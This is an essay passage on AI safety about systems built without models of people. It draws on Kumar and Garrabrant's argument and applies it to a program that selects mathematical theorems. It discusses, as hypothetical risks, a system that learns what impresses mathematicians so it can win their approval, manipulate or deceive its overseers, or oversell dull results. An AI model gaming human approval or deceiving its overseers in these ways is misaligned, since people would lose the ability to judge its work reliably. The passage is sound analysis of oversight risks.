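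The choice of proxy is probably the human influence that is hardest to remove. A program could search for its own proxy, but a person would have to choose the criterion for success. People study compression and proof length because these seem related to the mathematics they like. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much information a system has taken from people, and what kind, than whether it is free of human influence.

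### Building systems without models of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) recommend that AI safety researchers do more work on useful systems that do not model people. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about human preferences, approval or behaviour in order to predict or imitate them. They think safety researchers have neglected systems without human models, though they don't claim that using such models is always a mistake.

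Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that people can check a system's work more reliably when the system knows nothing about them. If such a system produces a design that looks good to people, its appearance is fairly good evidence that the design is good. A system that has learned what people approve of may have found a bad design that looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so that high marks are weaker evidence of what the student knows.

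The same reasoning applies to choosing theorems. Suppose that 1% of a program's theorems are worth knowing, and that mathematicians approve of 90% of those and 1% of the others. An approved theorem then has about a 48% chance of being worth knowing. If the program learns what impresses mathematicians and gets them to approve of 50% of its worthless theorems, the chance falls below 2%. A proof checker wouldn't help, since all the theorems are true. The example assumes that a theorem's worth can differ from its first reception. Even someone who thinks the mathematical community decides a theorem's worth can accept this, because the community changes its mind.

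Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the system. A system with a good psychological model of people would be better able to manipulate them or hide what it was doing, and an error in its goals could do more harm. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of a compression score, the program would fill its library with clutter, but the same mistake with a measure of human preferences could make a powerful system seek out what people most want to avoid.

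They mention theorem proving as a task that one can specify without referring to people, but ask how anyone would use success at it to make the future better. An intrinsic proxy for mathematical interest could supply part of the answer, by letting the program decide which theorems to prove without consulting a model of mathematicians.

Whether it would do so depends on why the proxy works. If Gowers is right that interest reflects objective features of mathematics, a program could follow those features without any information about humans. Venkatesh, however, thinks that arithmetic modulo a prime stands out partly because it suits human psychology, since it lets us reuse addition, division and other operations we learned at school. He also imagines a formal language in which the number of times a symbol appears shows how difficult an argument is for a human to understand. He says this language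 would in effect be a model of part of our brains. A proxy that matched human taste very closely because it reflected human psychology would also be a human model, even if its designer had used only proofs to build it.

A score computed from Mathlib would carry some information about the mathematicians who wrote it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that abstract puzzles likewise contain information about their designers. The danger is probably small here, because knowing that mathematicians like short statements and finite fields would do little to help a program deceive them. Most of today's strongest mathematical systems depart much further from the proposal, because they train on ordinary human writing.

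Garrabrant discussed the proposal again in 2021 with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. The main counterargument was that people could make a system much safer by overseeing its reasoning, but the system would then be likely to learn about its overseers. Mathematicians who rated every theorem during training would create this problem. They could instead select from the program's output after it had finished, which would teach the program nothing. But if they kept rejecting unsatisfactory versions and building new ones, the process would still favour programs that pleased them. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise this effect but consider it weaker than that of training a system directly on human approval.

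A program that chose without a model of mathematicians might also choose things that none of them wanted. This would matter little if people posed the problems, as they did for AlphaProof, which took an unusual route but still reached a correct answer. It would matter much more if the program explored freely. Venkatesh thinks machine reasoning could change mathematical language so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could understand one another only with great effort. A program with no human training might develop something even stranger, with theorems that a computer could check but no one had reason to read.

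Someone could translate the results, but a translator has to know what readers already understand and what they find difficult. A machine translator would need a model of its human readers. Keeping the translator separate from the program that chooses the theorems would prevent its ability to please readers from influencing the choice, but the translator could still make a dull theorem sound important. Human translators would avoid this risk, but they would first have to find the time to understand the program's mathematics.
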